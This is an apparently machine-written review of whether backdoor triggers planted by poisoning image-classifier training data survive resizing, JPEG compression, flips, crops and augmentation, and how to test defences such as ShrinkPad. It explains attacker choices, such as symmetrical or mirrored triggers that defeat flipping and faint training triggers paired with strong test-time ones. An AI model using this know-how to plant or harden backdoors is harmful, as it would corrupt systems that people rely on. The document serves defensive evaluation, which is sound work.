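# Whether backdoor triggers survive image resizing, compression and data augmentation

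## Backdoor triggers and the image operations they meet

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on a large number of labelled examples. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in such a network. The network still classifies ordinary pictures about as well as before, but when any picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the network assigns it to a class the attacker chose.

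Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the attack in *BadNets* (2017) and tested it on a street-sign detector. They trained the detector to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if it bore a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. This worked on 90.3% of the doctored signs, while average accuracy on untouched signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

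Images usually go through several processing steps between an attacker and a neural network. Websites compress them, dataset builders shrink them, training software randomly mirrors and crops them, and deployed systems usually resize them to fit the network's input. All of these steps alter pixels, and a trigger is made of pixels, so routine image handling might destroy triggers as a side effect, or an operator might be able to remove them by adding a step or two.

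### A square that means "deer"

One small case will do for most of what follows. CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that include frogs, ships and deer. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, stamped a 3-by-3 square of black and white pixels in the bottom right corner of some training images and gave all of those images the label "deer". A training image that carries the trigger in this way is a poisoned image, and deer is the target class. The stamping follows a simple formula:

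x_poisoned = (1 − α) ⊗ x + α ⊗ x_trigger

Here x is the original image, x_trigger is the trigger image, ⊗ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and α has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel that sets how much the trigger covers the original. For the corner square, α is 1 in nine pixels and 0 in the other 1,015.

During training, the network learns to predict the labels of ordinary images from what frogs and ships look like. The poisoned images are all labeled "deer", whether they show frogs or ships, so the network learns to predict that label from the square, the only feature that predicts it. After training, it classifies a photograph of a frog as "frog", but classifies the same photograph with the square added as "deer".

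Two numbers describe how well a backdoor attack has worked. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images from other classes that the network assigns to the target class. If the target class is "deer", images of real deer are excluded because "deer" is the right answer for them. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on images without the trigger, measured after the same preprocessing. Li and colleagues obtained an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 91.9% with VGG-19, a widely used network design. A trigger's transformation robustness is the attack success rate that remains when the triggered images are transformed before measuring. Good clean accuracy is no evidence that a network is safe. When Gu and colleagues put a backdoor into a network that reads handwritten digits, its error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so it would have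 passed an ordinary validation test.

This is a dirty-label attack because it relabels frogs as deer. Its weakness is that anyone who looks at the poisoned images can see that the labels are wrong. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) hid 100 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the whole set by how badly each label fitted. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 or so most suspicious.

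In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images already belong to the target class and keep their correct labels, so a human checker might see a slightly odd picture of a deer, labelled "deer". This makes the attack harder, because a network can learn to recognise the deer by its ordinary features without relying on the trigger. When Turner and colleagues stamped the trigger on correctly labelled images and changed nothing else, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one class out of ten, even with 25% poisoning. They then distorted the poisoned images slightly to make the real content harder to learn from, so that the trigger became the easier cue. A trigger that has to compete with real content would probably suffer more from anything that obscures it during training.

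### Kinds of trigger

The corner patch of *BadNets* replaces a few pixels in a fixed place and is easy to see. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, instead blended a whole pattern, either a cartoon or random noise, faintly into the photograph, in effect using the same small α everywhere. A norm-bounded perturbation limits how far any pixel value may move. The checkerboard pattern of Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, shifts no value by more than 10 steps on the 255-step scale, yet in a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 it reached a 95.72% success rate with 20 poisoned images out of 50,000.

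Other triggers add no visible object or pattern. The warping trigger in *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the whole picture slightly and smoothly. People who inspected the results missed 38.6% of the warped images, against at most 8.7% for four older triggers. Frequency-domain triggers alter spatial frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness or colour changes across an image (fine detail has high spatial frequency, a clear sky has low). One such trigger, FTrojan, from *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021), alters a few medium and high frequencies in the colour information, which spreads the change thinly over every part of the picture. *Color Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shifts the colour of all pixels by the same amount, rather like a tint.

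A trigger can also be a physical object. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers wearing sunglasses, bandanas, stickers and other everyday items, and used them as triggers to backdoor face recognition systems. The attacker does not even need to supply the object. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched public photo collections for objects, such as jeans, that already appear alongside many others. Existing photographs containing such an object can be turned into poisoned images by relabelling alone.

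A trigger's survival depends a good deal on where it sits in the image and how fine it is. Any operation that trims borders can remove a patch placed there. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, like the checkerboard, has the highest spatial frequency an image can hold, so any operation that smooths the image can weaken it. Wang and colleagues concede that a filter that removes fine detail could erase a high-frequency trigger, which is part of the reason they added a second component at medium frequency. A large pair of sunglasses has neither weakness. Jiang and colleagues argue that attackers who try to make triggers invisible tend to give up robustness to common image operations.

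### The operations

A flip mirrors the image, usually left to right. A crop keeps one rectangle of the image and discards the rest. Resizing recomputes the image on a coarser or finer grid, mixing nearby original pixels to make each new one. A blur replaces every pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Lossy compression, such as JPEG, saves space by storing an approximation of the image that loses mostly fine detail. JPEG's quality factor is usually a number from 1 to 100, and lower numbers discard more detail.

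Two other operations, mixup and CutMix, are used only in training because they change labels as well as pixels. Mixup overlays two training images and averages their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and splits the label according to area. If mixup combines a poisoned image with an ordinary image of a ship in equal parts, the network gets a half-strength square and a label that is half "deer" and half "ship".

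### From upload to classification

A poisoned image, such as a frog with the square in its corner and the label "deer", has to get into a developer's dataset before training. In the setting that Yang and colleagues assume, the developer gathers pictures from several outside sources, and the attacker controls some of the pictures but not the training. A host may recompress the file on the way, and the developer will probably shrink it. Shrinking alone can destroy a small trigger. If the attacker stamped the 3-by-3 square on a photograph of 320 by 320 pixels, and the developer reduced it to 32 by 32 by averaging each block of 10 by 10, the nine stamped pixels would make up only 9% of a single pixel. Li and colleagues avoided this risk by stamping images that were already 32 pixels wide.

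During training, augmentation software randomly changes each image every time it is used, so that the network trains on more varied images than the dataset contains. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 adds a 4-pixel border on each side and crops a random 32-by-32 window from the result. Of the 81 possible windows, 25 keep the corner square whole (only one in its original position), 24 cut off part of it, and 32 remove it entirely. A random flip would then move what remains to the opposite side half of the time.

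The random crop changes on every pass through the data, so a trigger cut off in one pass may be whole in another. Li and colleagues trained VGG-19 for 164 passes, over which a poisoned image stamped before cropping would show the whole square about fifty times. They instead cropped the images first and stamped them afterwards, so the square was in exactly the same place in every poisoned image. An attacker who only contributes images to a dataset can't do that, because their trigger is added before augmentation. Turner and colleagues used this order and warned that crops and flips may then hide the trigger from the network. The order is easy to overlook in the description of an experiment, but it changes what the result means for a defender.

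Still, augmentation does not reliably keep a backdoor out. Wenger and colleagues trained with flips, rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 10% of the image's width or height, applied to both clean and poisoned photographs. With a quarter of the training data poisoned, six of the seven objects they used as triggers reached an attack success rate of at least 98% on one network. The seventh, a pair of earrings, reached 69%, which they attributed to its position off the face, an area the network uses little.

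After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and the attacker submits a new picture of a frog with the square added, hoping the network will label it "deer". The system decodes the file, resizes it to 32 by 32 and perhaps crops it to the centre. If these steps shift the square or wash it out, the network may well label the picture "frog". To study this stage alone, Wenger and colleagues applied blur, compression and noise only to their test photographs and left the trained networks unchanged, so any fall in attack success had to come from damage to the trigger. In newer tests, *BackdoorIDS* (2026), a detector of triggered inputs, caught slightly fewer triggered images from one attack at JPEG quality 20. The attack did not succeed more often, apparently because the compressed triggers had stopped working.

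Storage and augmentation therefore affect implanting, when the network learns to link the square with deer. Preprocessing before classification affects activation, when someone uses the square on the trained network. If implanting fails, there is no backdoor, and nothing the attacker sends later will create one. But a backdoor that fails to activate remains in the weights, and a stronger or better-placed trigger might still set it off.

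Chen and colleagues recommended that attackers make the trigger faint in the training images, where someone might notice it, and strong at test time. They blended sunglasses into 57 training faces at a fifth of full strength, then tested with the sunglasses at full strength, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. But Li and colleagues found that a backdoor learned from a fixed trigger may fail when the trigger's appearance or position changes at test time. Compressing the training images therefore seems to have a different effect from compressing the test images, because a network that has learned a compressed square as its trigger may still respond to a compressed square at test time.

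Some defenders control only some of these steps. Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker runs the whole training process and hands over a finished network, much as Gu and colleagues did in their outsourcing scenario. The attacker then controls storage and augmentation, and the buyer can only alter the input images unless they retrain or repair the network.

Any processing the buyer applies to incoming images also affects the clean ones. Replacing every input with a grey rectangle, for example, would defeat every trigger but make the classifier useless. In the *BadDet+* (2026) experiments, JPEG compression reduced a backdoor's success against object detectors only modestly, and mainly at settings that had already begun to harm the detection of ordinary objects. Anyone relying on image processing as a defense therefore needs to know which triggers survive which operations, and how much accuracy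 on clean images is lost in removing the others.

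## How to measure whether a trigger survives

Suppose a developer has the CIFAR-10 classifier with the "deer" backdoor and wants to know whether compressing every incoming picture would protect it. The number to measure is the trigger's transformation robustness under compression. Li and colleagues write this as a formula, in which S is the process that adds the trigger, T is the transformation and C is the classifier:

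R_T(S) = ASR(T(S)) = Pr[ C(T(S(x))) = y_target | y ≠ y_target ]

R_T(S) is the probability that the model assigns the target class to an image x, whose true class y is a different one, after the trigger is added and then the transformation T is applied. It runs from 0 (the trigger never works after the transformation) to 1 (it always does). T can be one operation or a chain, such as decoding a file, shrinking the picture and cropping it. If T leaves the image unchanged, R_T(S) is the ordinary attack success rate. A tester needs that figure too, because a 50% success rate after compression is a large drop for a trigger that worked on every uncompressed image but a small one for a trigger that worked on 52% of them.

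For a network that is already trained, the test goes like this:

1. Take test images from every class except the target class and make two copies of each.
2. Add the trigger to one copy, at the size and in the file format the attacker would use.
3. Apply T to both copies with the same settings.
4. Classify both, and record whether each label is the target class, the correct class or some other class.
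5. Measure clean accuracy on transformed images from all classes, including the target.
6. Repeat at other severities, and on networks trained separately.

### Why the trigger goes on first

If the tester shrinks each photograph to 32 by 32 pixels and then stamps the 3-by-3 square, the network always receives a perfect square, and the attack succeeds no matter how badly shrinking would have damaged the trigger. This computes ASR on S(T(x)) instead of T(S(x)), so the result is the ordinary attack success rate on shrunken photographs.

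It is easy to add the trigger after resizing by mistake, because software often resizes pictures as it loads them and adding a trigger after loading is convenient. The worked example in *Adding New Attacks*, a guide to the BackdoorMBTI toolkit for testing backdoor defences, resizes the trigger to the network's input size and then overlays it. That is a reasonable way to build a standard attack, but the trigger is never shrunk along with the picture, as it would be in a real upload.

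The correct order for adding the trigger and transforming the image depends on where the attacker intervenes. *BadNets*-style attackers add the trigger to an image and can't control what happens to it afterwards. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) describes attackers who instead tamper with the augmentation step, so that an ordinary-looking transformation becomes the trigger. Earlier processing can't damage this trigger, so a fair test would apply only the operations that come after augmentation.

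### Settings that change the answer

The procedure above doesn't change the trained network, so it measures whether the trigger still activates an existing backdoor. To measure whether the backdoor can still be implanted, the tester transforms the poisoned images before training, then tries the untransformed trigger on the trained network. A developer who compresses every incoming image needs a third test, with compression both before training and when the trained network is tested.

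*Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reports results for a ResNet-34 network trained with JPEG compression as augmentation and then attacked through JPEG compression. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 0.2% of images when 0.1% of the training set was poisoned, 79% when 0.4% was poisoned, and 98% when 3% was poisoned. Clean accuracy stayed between 94% and 95%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the attack succeeded on 61% of images with only 0.1% poisoning. Testing only the lowest poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 would have led to the conclusion that JPEG compression stops the attack.

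Ordinary augmentation can have the same effect unintentionally. In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-10 networks with a patch in one corner and tested them with it in another. A network trained on a top-left patch also responded to one in the top right, but not to one in either bottom corner. Yet when Li and colleagues mirrored their test images, which moves a patch to the opposite corner of the same row, their attack almost entirely failed. The results may differ because Li and colleagues stamped the trigger after augmentation, so it never moved during training, whereas randomly mirroring poisoned images would teach a network to respond to both corners. Wu and colleagues do not test this explanation, and the effect disappeared on CIFAR-100. Still, a result for flipping is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports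 what the training software did to the poisoned images.

The severity of an operation matters as much as its type. JPEG compression at quality 20 changes an image much more than at quality 90, so a useful test covers a range of settings and reports clean accuracy at each one. For resizing, the tester should also state the method. Averaging blocks of 10 by 10 pixels would leave a faint trace of the 3-by-3 square in the earlier example, but keeping one pixel from each block and discarding the other 99 would leave either a full-strength pixel of the square or nothing.

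Some transformations use fixed settings, while others, such as random crops, draw them at random. With random settings, R_T(S) is an average over the draws, which can hide a weakness. If R_T(S) is 8% and every attempt on a picture has an independent 8% chance of success, an attacker who can submit the same picture ten times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. If the settings are fixed and the trigger works on 8% of pictures, resubmitting a picture that failed does not help. A tester can distinguish these cases by transforming each triggered image several times.

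The attacker also chooses how strong to make the trigger at test time. Testing only the faint version used in the poisoned images will understate the danger, since Turner and colleagues could raise the success rate of many of their partly successful attacks to nearly 100% by making the trigger more visible. The tester should therefore try the strongest trigger that the attacker could plausibly use without being noticed, which may be very strong for an automated system where nobody looks at the inputs.

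### Controls

A network can learn the traces that a transformation leaves in an image, which can make a trigger appear to survive when it hasn't. One of the defences that Li and colleagues studied shrinks the image by a few pixels and fills the gap with black. They also trained networks on poisoned images transformed in this way, to see whether the trigger would then survive the defence. If only the poisoned images had black edges, the network could learn to label images with black edges "deer", and the defence itself would set off the backdoor at test time, even if the trigger was gone. Li and colleagues therefore applied the same random transformations to the benign training images in this experiment, so that black edges no longer predicted the label.

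Compression creates the same problem. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, point out that some earlier attacks use compression artefacts as the trigger and rely on the benign images being uncompressed. In a real dataset, the host usually compresses every image, so the artefacts no longer distinguish poisoned images from benign ones. In one of their own experiments, the encoder preserves some regions of a poisoned image better than others to protect an existing trigger. The uneven quality could itself become a trigger, so they also compressed the benign images unevenly, using patterns from randomly chosen poisoned images.

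The untriggered copies in the procedure provide a second control. Heavy compression or blurring can make an image ambiguous, and networks sometimes favour one class for ambiguous images. If that class is the target, the network will assign some images to it even without the trigger.

Here is a hypothetical case. A tester compresses 200 triggered images, and the network labels 16 of them "deer", an attack success rate of 8%. Another 200 images would probably give a slightly different count. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that behaves well for small percentages, estimates the range of true rates compatible with the result:

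[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

If a trigger works on 8% of 200 test images, the 95% Wilson score interval for its true success rate is about 5.0% to 12.6%. An attack that works on one image in eight would be serious, and 200 images are too few to rule it out.

The tester then checks the 200 compressed copies without the trigger, and the network labels 12 of them (6%) "deer". Subtracting this from the rate with the trigger leaves 2 percentage points, or four images, to attribute to the trigger. If the two sets were separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +7 points. But both sets show the same photographs, so it is better to count only the images whose label changed. The strongest possible evidence would be four images that switched to "deer" when the trigger was added and none that switched away. Even then, if the trigger did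 nothing and switches in either direction were equally likely, all four would go towards "deer" one time in sixteen.

Testing on more images narrows the interval. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images that are not deer, and a success rate of 8% on those would give an interval of 7.5% to 8.6%. But that interval covers only the choice of test images for one trained network. For *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) repeated one *BadNets* attack ten times against a range of defences. Clean accuracy was stable for most of them, but the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half. Wu and colleagues also report large swings when they repeat an attack with a different random choice of images to poison. Adding test images will not reduce this variation, so a tester should train several networks and report the spread between them.

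A third control is to run the triggered images through a network trained without any poisoned images. A large or vivid trigger might look a little like the target class to any network, even one without a backdoor. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, average attack success rates on unpoisoned networks were below 1%, about what random guessing among 100 classes would give. Their triggers evidently did little on their own, but the control is worth repeating after a transformation that changes how the trigger looks.

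### A ruined trigger or a ruined picture

The grey rectangles from the earlier example show why a low attack success rate is not enough. The network would give every input the same label, say "ship". None of the triggered images would be classified as "deer", so the attack success rate would be 0%, but clean accuracy would be 10%, because only a tenth of the test images show ships.

Wu and colleagues also measure robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their correct class. Robust accuracy and attack success rate add up to at most 100%, and the remainder is the share of triggered images assigned to some other wrong class. If a transformation removes the trigger and leaves the picture usable, robust accuracy should rise to about the level of clean accuracy under the same transformation. With grey rectangles, robust accuracy would be 11%, and the other 89%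 of triggered images would be misclassified.

Single scores that combine these figures need care. The defence effectiveness rate in *BackdoorBench* is

DER = [ max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1 ] / 2

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. Li and colleagues' network had a clean accuracy of 91.9% and an attack success rate of 100%. On that network, grey rectangles would cut clean accuracy by 81.9 points and attack success by 100 points, for a score of 0.59, which is higher than the score for doing nothing. Wu and colleagues also propose a score that uses the rise in robust accuracy instead of the fall in attack success, and grey rectangles would score 0.15 on it.

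A trigger can survive damage to the image, so judging a distortion only by how bad the images look can greatly overestimate its effect on the trigger. Li and colleagues added random noise to test images given to a ResNet-34 network. At the strongest setting, clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 36.4%, but the *BadNets* attack still worked on 100% of triggered images.

Average clean accuracy can also hide damage to particular classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that repair a backdoored network instead of processing its inputs. In one CIFAR-100 case, a repair cut the attack success rate to 0.05% and raised overall clean accuracy by 0.72 points, yet one class lost between 24 and 26 points. Averaging can hide damage from preprocessing in the same way, because with C equally common classes, a loss of δ in one class lowers the average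 by only δ/C. For example, mirroring the input to a traffic-sign classifier would turn "keep left" into "keep right". With 43 equally common classes, getting both of those signs wrong every time would lower average accuracy by less than 5 points, even though the classifier would be unfit to deploy.

### What the benchmarks cover

Benchmarks run many attacks against many defences under the same conditions, but they mostly do not show whether a trigger survives resizing or compression. An early exception, *TROJANZOO* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), includes among its 15 defences one that shrinks each input and enlarges it again. The larger BackdoorBench has 32 defences and 11,492 attack-and-defence pairings, but none of the defences is plain resizing, JPEG compression or blurring. The closest is probably TeCo, which detects triggered images by distorting each input in several ways and checking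 how consistent the network's label stays. Its results measure detection, so they do not show how often a distorted trigger still works.

*BackdoorMBTI* (2024) extends the comparison to types of data other than images and adds standard handling of poor data quality and wrong labels. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with defences that inspect data, change training or repair networks, but did not include simple preprocessing. Their review found that fewer than half of the papers reported clean accuracy, without which it is impossible to tell whether the trigger was destroyed or the whole image was degraded. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence.

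For particular operations, papers on individual attacks provide better evidence. Yang and colleagues tested their checkerboard trigger against several severities of JPEG compression and of a filter that removes fine detail, and reported clean accuracy as well. *BadDet+* covers a range of JPEG settings but no other operation. These researchers designed the triggers they tested and chose operations relevant to their own attacks, so results from different papers are hard to compare.

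Image size is a bigger gap. Over 73% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits 28 pixels wide. Only about 20% were tested on ImageNet, whose photographs are large enough to need shrinking. BackdoorBench uses images 32 or 64 pixels wide, and following its public instructions creates the standard square directly on a 32-pixel grid. It also publishes backdoored networks with their triggered test images, so anyone can compress or blur those images and measure whether the triggers still work. But testing whether a trigger survives shrinking from a full-size photograph to 32 pixels requires starting again from the photograph.

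## Flipping, cropping, resizing and recolouring the input

Moving a trigger by a few pixels can stop it working. Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a 3-by-3 square, this time black and grey, in the bottom right corner, then changed only the square's position in the test images. The attack always succeeded when the square was in its original corner, but succeeded less than half the time when it was two or three pixels away, which is less than a tenth of the image's width.

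The square's position can matter even though these networks are convolutional. Their early layers slide small pattern detectors, called filters, across the whole picture, so a filter that responds to the square in one corner also responds to it in another. But later layers combine the responses on coarser and coarser grids, and the final label can depend on where in the grid a response occurred. The square was always in the same corner during training, so the network was never trained to associate a square elsewhere with "deer". Ordinary photographs also contain many small dark and bright details in other places, which the network probably learned to ignore.

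The trigger's appearance also matters. The square's pixels had values of 0 and 128 on a 0-to-255 scale. When Li and colleagues lowered the 128, the attack success rate fell sharply, but raising it made no difference. This fits earlier advice from Chen and colleagues that an attacker can train with a faint trigger and test with a strong one.

### Flip and ShrinkPad

A defender usually doesn't know what the trigger looks like or where it is, but can move it by moving the whole image. Li and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on incoming images, without changing the trained networks. Their trigger was a black and white square.

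The simpler operation, Flip, mirrors the image from left to right, which moves the square to the bottom left corner. On VGG-19, flipping cut the attack success rate from 100% to 1.1%. Clean accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%, because mirrored objects are still recognisable.

Flipping an image does not affect a trigger that looks the same in a mirror. The clean-label attack in these experiments used a symmetrical trigger, which worked on 95.6% of images before flipping and 95.7% after. An attacker can make such a trigger by copying a patch into all four corners. Flipping is also completely predictable, so an attacker who knows that the system mirrors every input can add a mirrored trigger, which the system then flips back to its original form.

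ShrinkPad is harder to predict. It works as follows:

1. Shrink the image by a few pixels with bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones.
2. Place the smaller image at a random position on a black background of the original size.
3. Classify the result.

ShrinkPad-4 shrinks a 32-pixel image to 28 pixels, which leaves five possible positions in each direction, or 25 in all. The trigger square moves in 24 of them, by up to four pixels horizontally and vertically. It also always shrinks to about 2.6 pixels across, and its edges mix with the surrounding image. On VGG-19, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 1.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 87.6%.

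Ordinary mistakes could account for nearly all of that 1.6%. A network that misclassifies 12.4% of images and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes would label about 1.4% of the other animals and vehicles "deer" with no trigger present. If all 25 positions are equally likely, the square returns to its original corner 4% of the time, so the shrinking must usually have disabled the trigger even there.

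A milder setting protects much less. On VGG-19, ShrinkPad-2, which shrinks the image by only two pixels, left the square working on 22.7% of images. The figure was 40.8% for a faint version of the square, blended in at 20% strength, and 67.1% for the symmetrical trigger. Shrinking by four pixels brought all three below 5% on both VGG-19 and ResNet-34.

Li and colleagues also looked at which pixels influenced the network's decision. On triggered images, these were mostly in the trigger. After ShrinkPad-4, they were mostly on the object, and the network's internal activity resembled its activity on clean images. ShrinkPad-4 had evidently disabled the trigger without ruining the picture. However, these results are for a trigger that never varied in training. An attacker who randomly flips and shrinks the poisoned images before training can make the trigger survive both operations.

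### Noise and colour changes

Operations that leave the trigger in place weakened the attack far less. The square still worked every time under the strongest random noise, which had a standard deviation of 20 steps and reduced clean accuracy to 36.4%. The faint square did almost as well in Li and colleagues' tests, with an attack success rate of 99.5% at a clean accuracy of 46.0%. The noise was not small compared with the square, which changes a pixel by at most 51 steps at 20% strength. But a filter that combines nine pixels averages out much of their noise, which may be why the square still worked.

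Li and colleagues then randomly changed the hue, contrast, brightness and saturation of the test images. Even at the strongest setting, the black and white square worked on 100% of images under each of the four changes. The lowest rate for any trigger was 92.6%, for the symmetrical trigger under brightness changes.

The hue and saturation results are limited evidence, because these operations don't change black and white pixels and so left the solid square unaltered. They might weaken a coloured trigger more, such as the tint that Jiang and colleagues used. The brightness result is harder to explain, because lowering the grey square's pixel value on its own had weakened the attack. One difference is that a brightness change also darkens the rest of the picture, so the square still stands out. Li and colleagues say they don't know exactly which changes in appearance matter, and they recommend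 that defenders move the trigger rather than change how it looks.

### Triggers that someone reproduces badly

An attacker who holds a printed trigger up to a camera may get its position, size or angle slightly wrong. Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, studied such errors using a backdoored face recognition network that distinguishes 2,622 people. They transformed only the trigger, a patterned square, before blending it into otherwise unchanged photographs. Their results therefore show how much distortion the trigger can withstand, but not how well preprocessing would work as a defence, since preprocessing would alter the face too.

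The attack success rate was 89% with an undamaged trigger. Misplacing the square trigger or covering part of it lowered the rate most. Covering the inner or upper-left part lowered it more than removing the same number of pixels at random, so the network relied on some parts of the pattern more than others. Shrinking the trigger lowered the rate much more than enlarging it did, and changing its sharpness made almost no difference.

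The attack success rate did not depend only on how far the square was from its original position. Moving the square towards the centre of the image raised the rate, and in the shifting tests it peaked at multiples of 8 pixels. Pasquini and Böhme suspect that JPEG caused the peaks, because it processes images in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. They found no imperceptible change to the trigger that brought the success rate below 50%.

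Eight volunteers then held printed copies of the trigger in front of a webcam, in positions that matched the digital tests. The printed triggers succeeded about as often as the digital ones, although the network's confidence was generally lower.

The same experiments show why a tester needs untriggered images as a control. When the face was small enough not to overlap the trigger's usual place, the backdoored network identified 32% of clean photographs as the target person. The original network's accuracy on these faces was only 54%, and the backdoor seems to have turned many of its errors into identifications of the target. In a second network, which estimates people's ages, the attack success rate never fell below 40%, even when the trigger was completely absent.

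### What resizing does to different patterns

Suppose software halves an image's width and height by averaging each 2-by-2 block of pixels, then enlarges it to its original size. A 6-by-6 patch lined up with the blocks shrinks to 3-by-3 and comes back as a slightly blurred 6-by-6 patch in the same place. A patch one or two pixels wide may blend into its surroundings.

For a pattern spread over the whole image, the result depends on its spatial frequency. Take a wave of brightness that runs across the picture and completes f cycles per pixel. Averaging neighbouring pixels in pairs changes its strength as follows:

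strength after = strength before × cos(πf)

If columns alternate between light and dark, f is 1/2 and the strength drops to zero. Enlarging the image afterwards cannot bring the pattern back. Shrinking the image this way would also erase the checkerboard of Yang and colleagues, which alternates in both directions. A wave with six cycles across a 32-pixel image keeps 83% of its strength, and a wave with one cycle keeps more than 99%.

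Shrinking an image by only a few pixels removes stripes less completely. If ShrinkPad-4 uses plain bilinear interpolation to shrink 32 columns of alternating stripes to 28, the stripes keep between 0% and 86% of their strength, depending on the column. This leaves a patchy pattern that the network wasn't trained on.

In *Lite-BD*, Miah and Bi (2026) compared ten operations on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, using 100 images and five attacks. Halving the image's size and enlarging it again reduced attack success most on average, ahead of blurring and then sharpening. They argue that averaging pixels breaks up triggers that depend on exact pixel placement.

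Accuracy results on traffic signs and CIFAR-10 images also suggest that ShrinkPad disrupts fine patterns. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) applied ShrinkPad to triggered images and measured robust accuracy. For FTrojan, the trigger made of medium and high frequencies, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 78.9% on CIFAR-10 and to 91.7% on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. For a pattern blended over the image, it reached only 33.8% on CIFAR-10 and 4.1% on GTSRB. The signs were still readable after ShrinkPad in the FTrojan test, so the blended pattern probably survived. Li and colleagues had reported success against a "blended" attack, but they used the faint 3-by-3 square, and ShrinkPad often fails against patterns that cover the whole image.

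ShrinkPad-4 sometimes works. Li and colleagues used a noise-like trigger that covered the whole picture, which they had computed to mislead a clean network. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 12.4% on VGG-19 and 6.2% on ResNet-34.

Smooth patterns also give mixed results. In Miah and Bi's tests, a low-frequency trigger still worked on 96.8% of images after ShrinkPad, but a trigger made of a regular wave of brightness worked on only 0.1%. One guess is that the wave survived the averaging but failed because ShrinkPad changes the spacing of the stripes, which may put light ones where the dark ones used to be.

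The effect on patches varies a lot between papers. Miah and Bi found that a 6-by-6 patch still worked on 49.5% of CIFAR-10 images after ShrinkPad, compared with 1.6% for the smaller square in Li and colleagues' experiment. Patch size alone may not explain the difference. In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) measured attack success rates after ShrinkPad of 7.4% for a 3-by-3-pixel patch and 9.4% for a 7-by-7-pixel patch. Training may matter more, because a network trained on randomly cropped poisoned images would respond to the patch in several positions.

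The loss of accuracy on clean images varies just as widely. On CIFAR-10, ShrinkPad reduced average clean accuracy in Miah and Bi's experiments from 93.3% to 69.6%, a much larger loss than Li and colleagues reported. On traffic signs, clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 8.2%, which makes the classifier useless even though the average attack success rate was only 17.3%. Yet Ahlers and colleagues' networks still classified most signs correctly after an operation of the same name, so a defender needs to test their exact version on their own classifier.

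### Larger photographs

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tested ShrinkPad on ImageNet-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, which they resized to 256 by 256 pixels. The table compares their ResNet-50 results with those on small images.

| Experiment | Trigger | Attack success rate, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 3-by-3 square | 100% → 1.6% | 91.9% → 87.6% |
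| Miah and Bi, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 6-by-6 patch | 100% → 49.5% | 95.0% → 69.9% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, ImageNet-10 | *BadNets* patch | 96.03% → 8.43% | 85.12% → 72.15% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, ImageNet-10 | Blended pattern | 99.97% → 19.50% | 83.26% → 65.02% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, ImageNet-10 | Simulated physical patch | 88.64% → 76.15% | 79.75% → 77.09% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, ImageNet-10 | Clean-label trigger | 97.16% → 77.78% | 75.16% → 37.89% |

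The *BadNets* patch remained fragile on larger photographs, but the simulated physical patch lost little. The same kind of attack had fallen from 99.99% to 10.13% on CIFAR-10, so results on small images were a poor guide to results on larger ones. The clean-label result is the worst for a defender, because ShrinkPad halved clean accuracy and the trigger still worked more than three-quarters of the time. With two separate triggers in each CIFAR-10 image, the attack succeeded 38.5% of the time after ShrinkPad, compared with 7.4% with one.

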